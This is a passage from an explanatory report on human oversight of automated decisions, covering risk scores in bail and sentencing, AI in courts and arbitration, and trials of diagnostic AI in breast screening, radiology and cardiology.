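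The EDPS based its description of oversight on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024), which sets out four conditions. An effective overseer needs enough power to change what the system does or its consequences, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. A tired or frightened person may lack that control. The Polish clerks formally had the power but were short of time and afraid of their supervisors. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, participants could reject any recommendation but probably couldn't see the pattern that made some recommendations discriminatory.

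Article 14 covers much of the first two conditions. The others depend mostly on the employer, and training can't meet them if employees expect to be punished for overriding the system. The EDPS illustrates a similar point about authority with the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used to set grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

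The EDPS says that a welfare system should alert an operator when, for example, income records conflict with what someone declared. Robodebt did the opposite in that situation. The EDPS also recommends that where operators rely heavily on a system's advice, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. A manager at a Polish job centre could have applied that rule by checking how often staff overrode the system.

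The EDPS's advice on explanations is less well supported. It wants systems to show how confident they are and why they reached a result, so that operators can assess the reasoning. Green's evidence suggests that explanations sometimes make people more trusting of wrong answers. Both could be right about different systems, since a confidence score that is low when the model is likely to be wrong is more useful than a plausible explanation of why it is right. An organisation would have to test its own display with its own staff to know whether it helps. Google's 2019 remedy of hiding the recommendation at first has better support, as Green reports that this can improve results.

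### Accountability for the whole system

Some financial regulators doubt that checking each output is the best use of effort. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered it more important to retain overall accountability. Firms had already been pressing the Bank on the subject. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported in February that industry participants saw traditional controls under strain as AI agents moved into core processes. Those firms would save money if regulators asked for fewer checks, but the problem they describe is real, because a person can't read a million outputs a day.

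Overall accountability would put responsibility on the executives who choose the system, set its limits and decide how many people review it. This answers Green's objection to blaming the clerk. It also suits errors that are visible only across many decisions, such as a bias against women. The AI Act allows a little of this, since banks can meet its monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, though they must still assign competent overseers.

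But an executive can't correct an error that nobody has found. Ministers and senior officials were answerable for Robodebt, and it still ran for about four years. Accountability also works best when the accountable person suffers from the errors. A bank's executives will soon hear about bad loans, because the bank loses the money, but not about creditworthy applicants whom the model refused. To hold them accountable for mistaken refusals, a regulator would have to make the bank re-examine a sample of refused applications and report the results.

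## Judges and risk scores in criminal courts

Many people who would let software decide on a loan would not let it send anyone to prison. One of the red lines Google set in 2019 concerned guilt and punishment, and American courts that use predictive software use it to advise a judge, who makes the final decision. Researchers have compared judges with algorithms unusually carefully, but mostly on bail decisions. The case for requiring a human to decide may be stronger for verdicts and sentences than for bail.

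### What a risk score tells a judge

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant on a promise to return, set cash bail (a sum they must deposit to get out), or keep them in jail until trial. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA combines the defendant's age with eight facts about their criminal history, and does not use race or sex. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge can override.

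The score is a prediction, but the recommendation also contains a value judgement. Suppose 20% of defendants with a certain score are arrested again. Whoever wrote the local formula had to decide whether 20% is too many, and another county could reasonably decide differently.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on risk scores concerns the sentence of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and sentenced him to a total of six years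 in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued on appeal that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process. The company kept the program's weights secret, so he couldn't check the score. The score described a group of similar offenders rather than Loomis, and it took sex into account.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three of Loomis's arguments against the use of a COMPAS risk score at his sentencing. The court found that he could check the answers that went into the score and argue that the result was wrong. It also found that using sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on it. The court accepted that a sentence determined by group data might violate due process, but this judge had other reasons for the sentence and was free to disregard the score. The use of COMPAS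 was therefore lawful largely because a human made the final decision.

The court also limited how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether they can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

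- the company has kept secret how the program weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant updating;
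- its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt the score but no way to correct it. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate minority offenders still doesn't know whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or a 4. Green's review found that automation bias persisted even when people were explicitly told to verify a system's output, so a printed warning probably changes little.

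The demand for independent reasons is also easier to meet than it looks. COMPAS bases its risk scores largely on criminal history, which is also one of the most common reasons for a long sentence. A judge can therefore cite the defendant's record as support for the score even though both rest on the same arrests. The trial judge said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. That may be true, but people are bad at identifying what influenced them, and nobody can check by rerunning the hearing without the score.

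### The outcomes nobody sees

To find out whether judges or algorithms predict better, researchers need to know what defendants do after release. They can't know this for defendants who stayed in jail.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same low risk score. A judge releases 80 of them, and 8 of those miss court or commit a crime. An algorithm would have released all 100, and between 8 and 28 of them would have missed court or committed a crime, depending on what the 20 detained defendants would have done. The judge may have detained those 20 because of something the score left out, such as a threat to a witness, so they may not resemble the 80 who were released.

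Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. If one judge releases nearly everyone with a low risk score, researchers can use that judge's cases to estimate how the low-scoring defendants whom stricter judges detain would have behaved if released.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences in leniency between judges to compare New York City's bail decisions with an algorithm's. In their simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to about 25% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to about 42% fewer people with no more crime. ("Crime" here includes failing to return to court.) A key problem, Kleinberg and colleagues concluded, is that judges respond to noise as if it were useful information. A later study of New York by Ashesh Rambachan estimated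 that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020, decided by 62 judges who had a risk score and could override it. This bears more directly on whether the human check works than the New York simulation, in which an algorithm decided alone. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

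The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't do worse merely for being stricter or more lenient than the people who wrote the formula. For example, they compared a judge who released 83% of defendants with a rule that released the 83% with the lowest scores. Where no judge released everyone below a given score, they extended the trend across judges to estimate what would have happened if one had.

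The judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. These results depend heavily on the random assignment of cases. Without it, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, because some outcomes are missing.

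The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

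A court that banned overrides would on average reduce misconduct in that city, but it would also lose the benefit of its best judges' overrides. It couldn't easily let only those judges override, because the estimates for individuals were too imprecise to identify most of them. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which outside facts are worth considering. They also point out that their method suits bail because the law gives bail judges one measurable aim, whereas a judge at sentencing may have several.

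### What changed when judges got the scores

Kentucky's experience suggests that judges can ignore most of a reform. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The release rate for these defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always complied, according to the American Constitution Society (2018).

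The recommendation still affected judges' decisions. Kentucky judges had received risk predictions before 2011, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the recommendation's effect from the prediction's. Albright compared cases just below and just above the high-risk cut-off, before and after the change, and allowed for judges who had previously ignored the predictions. The recommendation alone made lenient bail 30–40% more common in these borderline cases. This is compatible with the small rise in releases, since some defendants who avoided money bail would otherwise have paid it and been released.

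Albright argues that the recommendation protects the judge, because if a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. Lenient bail became about 15 percentage points more common even for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose scores gave judges no new information.

The protection didn't help all defendants equally. Albright reported in a presentation of the work that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. This doesn't prove prejudice in any one case, because judges see details that the score omits. Megan Stevenson, whose 2018 study of Kentucky was the first, found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for regional trends. Both may be right, because Stevenson measured who stayed in jail and Albright measured the bail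 that judges set.

A randomised trial can test more directly whether a score helps. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers gave judges the PSA in some cases and withheld it in others for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. A court clerk numbered the cases as they came in, and prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020).

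Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, about 40% of its cases, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They counted a decision as wrong if the judge set cash bail for someone who would have behaved without it, or released someone without cash bail who then misbehaved. They couldn't see every error, but randomisation let them measure the difference in error rates between judges who had the score and judges who didn't. For example, if each group contains 700 people who would have behaved, and judges with the score release 30 more of them without cash bail, those judges must have set unnecessary bail for 30 fewer.

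Judges agreed with the score's recommendations slightly more often when they saw them, but their error rate didn't change significantly. The score alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly because it recommended bail for more people who didn't need it. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, and it too was harsher than the judges, though this is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

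The studies of New York and the mid-Atlantic city held the release or jailing rate fixed when they measured accuracy, while the Dane County study tested the recommendation with its own strict cut-off. The results do not necessarily conflict, because an algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge and still make more mistakes if its threshold is set too low.

In a second trial, which covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, the judges' decisions were much harsher than the recommendations. The judges decided from paper files, without a hearing.

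| Share of all cases | Dane County, no score | Dane County, with score | Utah, no score | Utah, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge and recommendation agree | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

Imai and colleagues show that whether the Utah judges did better with the score depends on how one values the outcomes. The more harm one thinks unnecessary bail does, the better the decisions made with the score look. Counting wrong decisions can't settle the question. In Dane County, about 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so releasing everyone would have been the "right" decision about violence in roughly 19 cases out of 20, but few people would choose a bail policy on that basis alone.

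### Would an appeal to a human be enough?

Even if a machine judged more accurately than any human, there might still be a reason to have a person decide, or it might be enough to let people appeal to a person. *The right to human decision* reports that political bodies covering most of the world's population have endorsed human review of important automated decisions. That leaves open whether review should be automatic or happen only when someone asks.

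The main sceptical treatment is *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the legal scholar Aziz Huq. Huq considers whether such a right could rest on accuracy, on people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, on the need for individual and reasoned decisions, or on harm to others. He finds that none of these justifies a general right, and proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. If a calibrated system gives a group of defendants a 20% risk, the predicted outcome occurs for about 20% of them. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a sympathetic response, adds that the public's preference for human decisions may fade.

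Huq is convincingly sceptical of Loomis's complaint that the score described a group. A judge who expects a young man with five arrests to be arrested again also generalises from earlier defendants, though less openly.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that people who want to replace flawed human judges underestimate what judging a person involves, including emotional and moral considerations that algorithms can't yet handle. This objection could weaken as the technology improves.

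Dignity is a more lasting objection, at least for guilt and punishment. Bail depends on a prediction of what someone will do, whereas a conviction blames them for what they did. The Wisconsin court noted that sentences also serve purposes that COMPAS was not designed for, such as retribution. Later events can show that a bail prediction was wrong, but they cannot show that someone deserved four years rather than three, so it is hard to say what would make a sentencing machine more accurate. One can also argue that blame has to come from someone who understands what it is to do wrong and to lose years of one's life.

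A right to appeal doesn't answer this argument, because no person has judged a defendant who doesn't appeal. Nor does a judge's signature, unless the judge has considered the case. Some courts already fail that standard. The Utah judges never saw the defendants, and judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided before the hearings, which lasted under five minutes. A fair reply is that the legislature does the blaming when it sets the rules, as it does with automatic speeding fines. People accept those fines, but that may be because so little is at stake.

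Software can accept a defendant's statement and respond to it, and a defendant who wants to be heard by a person can get that on appeal. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes a reported Estonian plan of this kind, under which AI would rule on claims of up to €7,000 and the parties could appeal to a human judge. Estonia's justice ministry later denied that it was developing an AI judge. The arrangement seems reasonable for small debts, but in a bail case the appeal would have to be heard within hours, because a defendant who waits two weeks in jail for a human hearing may already have lost their job.

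Accountability is a weaker reason to require a human judge than one might expect. Voters can remove an elected judge, but that doesn't seem to improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but misconduct by defendants changed little. If Albright is right, a recommendation also lets the judge share the blame. An official who adopts the system and publishes its error rates could be at least as accountable as a judge, provided that someone can correct individual mistakes on appeal.

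Public legitimacy depends on beliefs that can change, so it can't justify a permanent rule. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that laypeople considered human judges fairer than AI judges, but that a hearing and understandable reasons helped narrow the gap. If that holds outside experiments, the public may care more about the procedure than about who runs it. For now, though, a court that many people reject has a practical problem even if its verdicts are excellent, which is a good reason to move slowly toward AI judges.

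A human judge can also show mercy. Someone who steals a car to get a dying child to hospital has committed a crime but may deserve leniency, and a legislature can't list every such case in advance. Appeals to a human can meet much of the need for mercy, because the people who need it are those who have received a harsh decision. Pardons already work this way. But an appeal helps only those who know to ask and can explain what is unusual about their case, whereas a trial judge may notice without being asked. The same discretion let Kentucky judges treat Black and white defendants with equal scores differently. Requiring judges to give written reasons for both lenient and harsh overrides would at least make such patterns easier to find.

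### What courts and arbitrators do now

Official rules mostly keep the decision with a person. In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court told courts that AI may assist judges but may not decide in their place, however far the technology advances. The judge remains responsible for the ruling and may decline the software's help. The court's rule is close to Google's position on criminal verdicts but covers every kind of case.

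Interim guidance for the US federal courts, issued in July 2025, cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and holds users accountable for work they do with it. The same month, California adopted a rule that requires any court allowing generative AI to have a policy on its use. The rule covers court staff and judges' administrative work, while a non-binding standard covers judges when they decide cases.

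Making a judge responsible for an order doesn't guarantee that anyone checks it. In July 2025, two federal judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled orders. They later explained that staff had used AI to help draft the orders and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

Arbitration, in which parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely on paper. The software assesses the claims and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it, and must approve it before it takes effect. Businesses choose this procedure, so it meets Google's condition that people have a meaningful choice about delegating a decision. The dignity argument is also weak here, because an award for late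 building work doesn't condemn anyone.

Nevada planned a similar arrangement for people appealing over unemployment benefits, who have no such choice of procedure. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the software would read the hearing transcript and evidence and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would review. Nevada wanted to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agreed would sign the ruling, while one who disagreed would have to revise it, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. These investigations could help the agency find faults in the software, but they would also give a busy referee a reason to sign rather than revise.

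## Doctors and diagnostic AI

Medicine offers some of the best evidence on whether a human check improves a machine's decisions, because diagnoses can be checked later. A biopsy can show whether a shadow on an X-ray was cancer, whereas no later event can show that a prison sentence was right. The results are mixed. In breast screening, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than radiologists working without it. In several other kinds of diagnosis, doctors with AI did better than doctors alone but no better than the AI by itself.

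### Three ways to divide a diagnosis

A hospital can have the AI advise a doctor, who reads every case and decides. Most diagnostic tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) work this way, according to *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The AI can also sort the cases, so that doctors read only the doubtful ones or give those more attention. Or the AI can read alone, and the patient gets a result without a doctor looking at the image.

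When an AI sorts scans, it can make many of the final decisions without a doctor. If it clears 700 of 1,000 scans as healthy and sends the other 300 to a doctor, only those 300 have a human in the loop. A less automated version has a doctor read every scan and uses the AI to decide which ones a second doctor should also read. A trial in Sweden tested this approach on more than 100,000 women.

### The Swedish breast screening trial

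European screening programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a consensus meeting can settle difficult cases. The work is tedious because nearly all the images show healthy tissue, and Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply.

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI-supported group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

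| Decision | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| How many radiologists read the image | Always two | The software decides |
| Whether the image looks suspicious | The radiologists | The radiologist or radiologists, who can see the software's score |
| What to do about a difficult case | Two radiologists at a consensus meeting | Two radiologists at a consensus meeting |
| Whether to recall the woman for tests | The radiologists | The radiologist or radiologists |

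A person made the final decision for every woman in the trial. The software determined only whose images didn't routinely need a second radiologist, which was about 49,000 of the 53,043 women in its group. It also marked suspicious areas on images scoring 8 or more, but the radiologists had instructions to read each image before turning the marks on.

| Result | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
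|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found | 262 | 338 |
| Women recalled | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| Recalled women without cancer (false positives) | 765 | 772 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |

In the AI-supported group, where most images had one fewer reader, doctors found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

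The trial's main purpose was to count interval cancers, which appear after a clear mammogram and before the next one (or within two years of the last one). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could easily be chance, since the data fit anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if they could rule out a 20% rise, and they narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that screening with AI support is not much worse at preventing interval cancers than screening without it, but doesn't show that it is better.

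Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have appeared within two years. The next screening might have found many of them, though finding them earlier may still help, as most were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Some might never have done any harm, and treating those would have harmed patients needlessly. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade growths, where needless treatment is the greatest concern.

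### What the radiologists contributed

The software flagged 655 mammograms as extra-high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Few reviewers in any field overrule a machine that often, especially when their instructions favor following it. Some of the roughly 400 women they didn't recall may have had cancer, but Hernström and colleagues credit the radiologists' willingness to dismiss flags with keeping false positives low.

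Recalling all 3,800 women with a score of 10 would have been far worse. The whole AI-supported group had only about 420 cancers, including those that appeared later, so at least 3,380 healthy women would have been recalled, compared with 772 in the trial. This comparison is somewhat unfair to AI reading alone, because the score was meant for sorting and anyone designing an autonomous system would pick a stricter cut-off. MASAI had no group in which the AI decided by itself, so the trial doesn't show how well that would have worked.

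The trial also can't separate the effects of sorting, scores and marks, since the radiologists got all of them together. But the researchers theorized that the scores might help by changing how likely radiologists think cancer is. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. A high score means cancer is much more likely, which should make radiologists more willing to report it, while a low score should make them less likely to raise a false alarm. The AI can help in this way even if it never points out anything the radiologist had overlooked.

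Other programmes have used AI as an additional reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the image went to the consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it, but the AI couldn't recall anyone itself. Hernström and colleagues report that replacing one of the two radiologists with AI in that study, and in a similar one in Hungary, raised detection by 4–5%, a much smaller gain than in MASAI.

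### Why radiologists can waste good advice

Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. They compared the answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI, which saw only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

Giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. Access to patients' clinical histories, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%. Ideally combining their judgments with the AI's predictions would have been more accurate than using either alone, but the radiologists didn't achieve this.

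The average concealed gains and losses that cancelled out. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and did harm when the AI was unsure. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse on average for having more of it, so the radiologists must have been making a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues describe their reasoning with an equation for the log-odds of disease (the logarithm of the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent):

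$$\ell_{\text{final}} = d \cdot \ell_{\text{own}} + b \cdot \ell_{\text{AI}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{own}}$ is the radiologist's own estimate and $\ell_{\text{AI}}$ is what the AI's prediction adds to it. In this formula $d$ is a weight, not the catch rate. Both weights should be 1. The radiologists gave their own estimate about the right weight but gave the AI's prediction too little, a mistake called automation neglect. Automation neglect alone would only have wasted some of the AI's benefit. The harm came from treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's estimate, although both were based on the same X-ray.

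Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is four times as common in the sick as in the healthy, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. The AI's prediction is based on the same shadow and nothing else, so it adds no information and the estimate should stay at 31%. A radiologist who counts the shadow again gets odds of 16 to 9, or 64%. One who also gives the AI only half the proper weight, doubling the odds instead of quadrupling them, gets 8 to 9, or 47%, which is still much too high. Radiologists can therefore trust the AI too little in general and still be misled by it.

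Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. For one common finding, radiologists would read about half the cases even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful. This is a form of threshold review, which tends to miss the AI's confident errors. The software was an image classifier from 2019, and with a newer one, the radiologist might be the better choice in fewer cases.

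In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severe narrowing of the aortic valve. Reading alone, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases, and they did only slightly better with help from an AI that flagged every severe case. Most of their errors were in an unusual form of the disease in which one of the standard measurements looks less alarming, and they kept making these errors after the AI had given them the right answer. They did read faster and more consistently with the AI.

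### The same pattern across many fields

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But, as Wilson and colleagues noted, they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, in this case by 0.23 standard deviations. If a hospital must have a doctor decide, the first comparison is the relevant one, and it favours giving the doctor AI. A hospital that is free to choose should look at the second, which often favours using only the doctor or only the AI.

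Two tasks from the same set of experiments show how much the combined result depends on whether the person or the AI is better alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

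Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the same studies and found that most never told participants whether they had been right. The combination tended to do better in the studies that gave this feedback, and explanations seemed to help only in those studies. The result is tentative because nobody had deliberately varied the feedback. It fits MASAI, in which radiologists learned from follow-up tests whether the women they recalled had cancer. The gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning when to trust the AI.

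### Trials with language models

Since 2023, much of the research has moved from software that reads images to language models that reason about a whole case. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial of 50 American doctors, which found that access to a language model barely improved their diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored far higher than they did.

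In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) thought the problem might be that doctors didn't know how to use the model. They built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's and commented on the differences. This worked better when they tested it with 70 doctors. In *HeartAgent* (2026), a small, non-randomised comparison, two cardiologists diagnosed 100 cases with and without an AI that was somewhat less accurate than they were.

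| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial, reasoning score | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, reasoning score | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| *HeartAgent*, correct diagnosis among the top three | 65% | 77% | 60% |

Doctors using the AI clearly did better than both the doctors alone and the AI alone only in *HeartAgent*, where the doctors alone were better than the AI. The trial by Everett and colleagues showed no sign that doctors using the AI improved on it, though the gap between them was small enough to be chance.

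The AI in that trial was also a poor independent check on the doctors. It was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. A doctor may take such a system's agreement as independent confirmation when the system has partly copied the doctor's answer.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-5.4, with 101 American doctors. The doctors wrote plans for managing cases that general doctors had referred to specialists, including which tests and drugs to order. Those with AI wrote better plans than those without it, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations from the AI. Had they included all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the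 AI's, so the doctors did contribute something the AI lacked.

The AI systems' own errors were of a kind that doctors may find hard to catch. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, and more than 80% of those errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. A doctor can look at a wrong drug on the screen and object to it. To notice a missing test, the doctor has to think of it unprompted, which means working through the case again. (Doing nothing would have been potentially severe in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.)

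Many doctors in the study by Wu and colleagues made little use of the AI they were given. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports that heart failure diagnoses didn't rise significantly overall in a British trial of an AI stethoscope, mainly because many doctors didn't use the device consistently.

### When the AI breaks down

In all these studies the AI worked about as well as usual, but the case for a human safeguard is strongest when it performs worse than usual. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested what happens then in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026).

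One study asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI described to them as 96% accurate. The advice was scripted, and it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the sound wave shown also came from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

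The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have scored higher by always agreeing with the AI. As the AI got worse, they did better than it but worse than physicians who judged the same sounds without help. In the last block, the AI's advice was always wrong, and the physicians rejected it 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

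Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, unprompted, that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly whether it had changed. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They had heard that the system was 96% accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement with it as a sign that they were getting worse.

Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Google suggested a similar remedy in 2019, and Green cited evidence that it can help. In the last block, the physicians who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group and ten recordings, the study is too small to show that judging first does harm, but it plainly didn't protect these physicians. Their unaided answers were no worse than before, so they must have been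 abandoning correct answers after seeing the AI's.

That suggests the remedy depends on what happens to the doctor's first answer. These physicians could revise theirs, and often did so for the worse. In the Swedish study with a third reader, the radiologists did not see the AI's result before giving their own, and disagreements went to a meeting. A hospital that wants an independent opinion probably has to do something similar and keep the first answer on record, which costs more than adding a screen that asks for the doctor's view.

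The experiment was harder than real practice in some ways and easier in others. More than a third of the participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students, though experience made no difference to the results. Participants had only a recording and could not see the patient. The task was easier in that participants were not tired or rushed, and the system collapsed within 40 cases. Real systems rarely fail that quickly, and a slow decline would be harder to notice.

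Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and manufacturers should watch for malfunctions, since they can see results from many patients. But counting how many recordings the AI called abnormal would not have revealed this malfunction. Half the recordings in each block were abnormal, and the AI called six, seven, six and then five out of ten abnormal. Its total was therefore exactly right in the fourth block, where every answer was wrong. To catch such a fault, a hospital has to compare the AI's answers with confirmed diagnoses.

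### Losing the skill

A doctor can take over from a broken AI only if they can still do the work themselves. In 1983, Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they don't use, and there is now some support for this from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen as the doctor moves the camera. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the evidence of benefit from AI is strongest in colonoscopy and breast screening.

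*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The doctors were experienced, but a few months of regular help from AI seems to have made them worse at finding adenomas without it.

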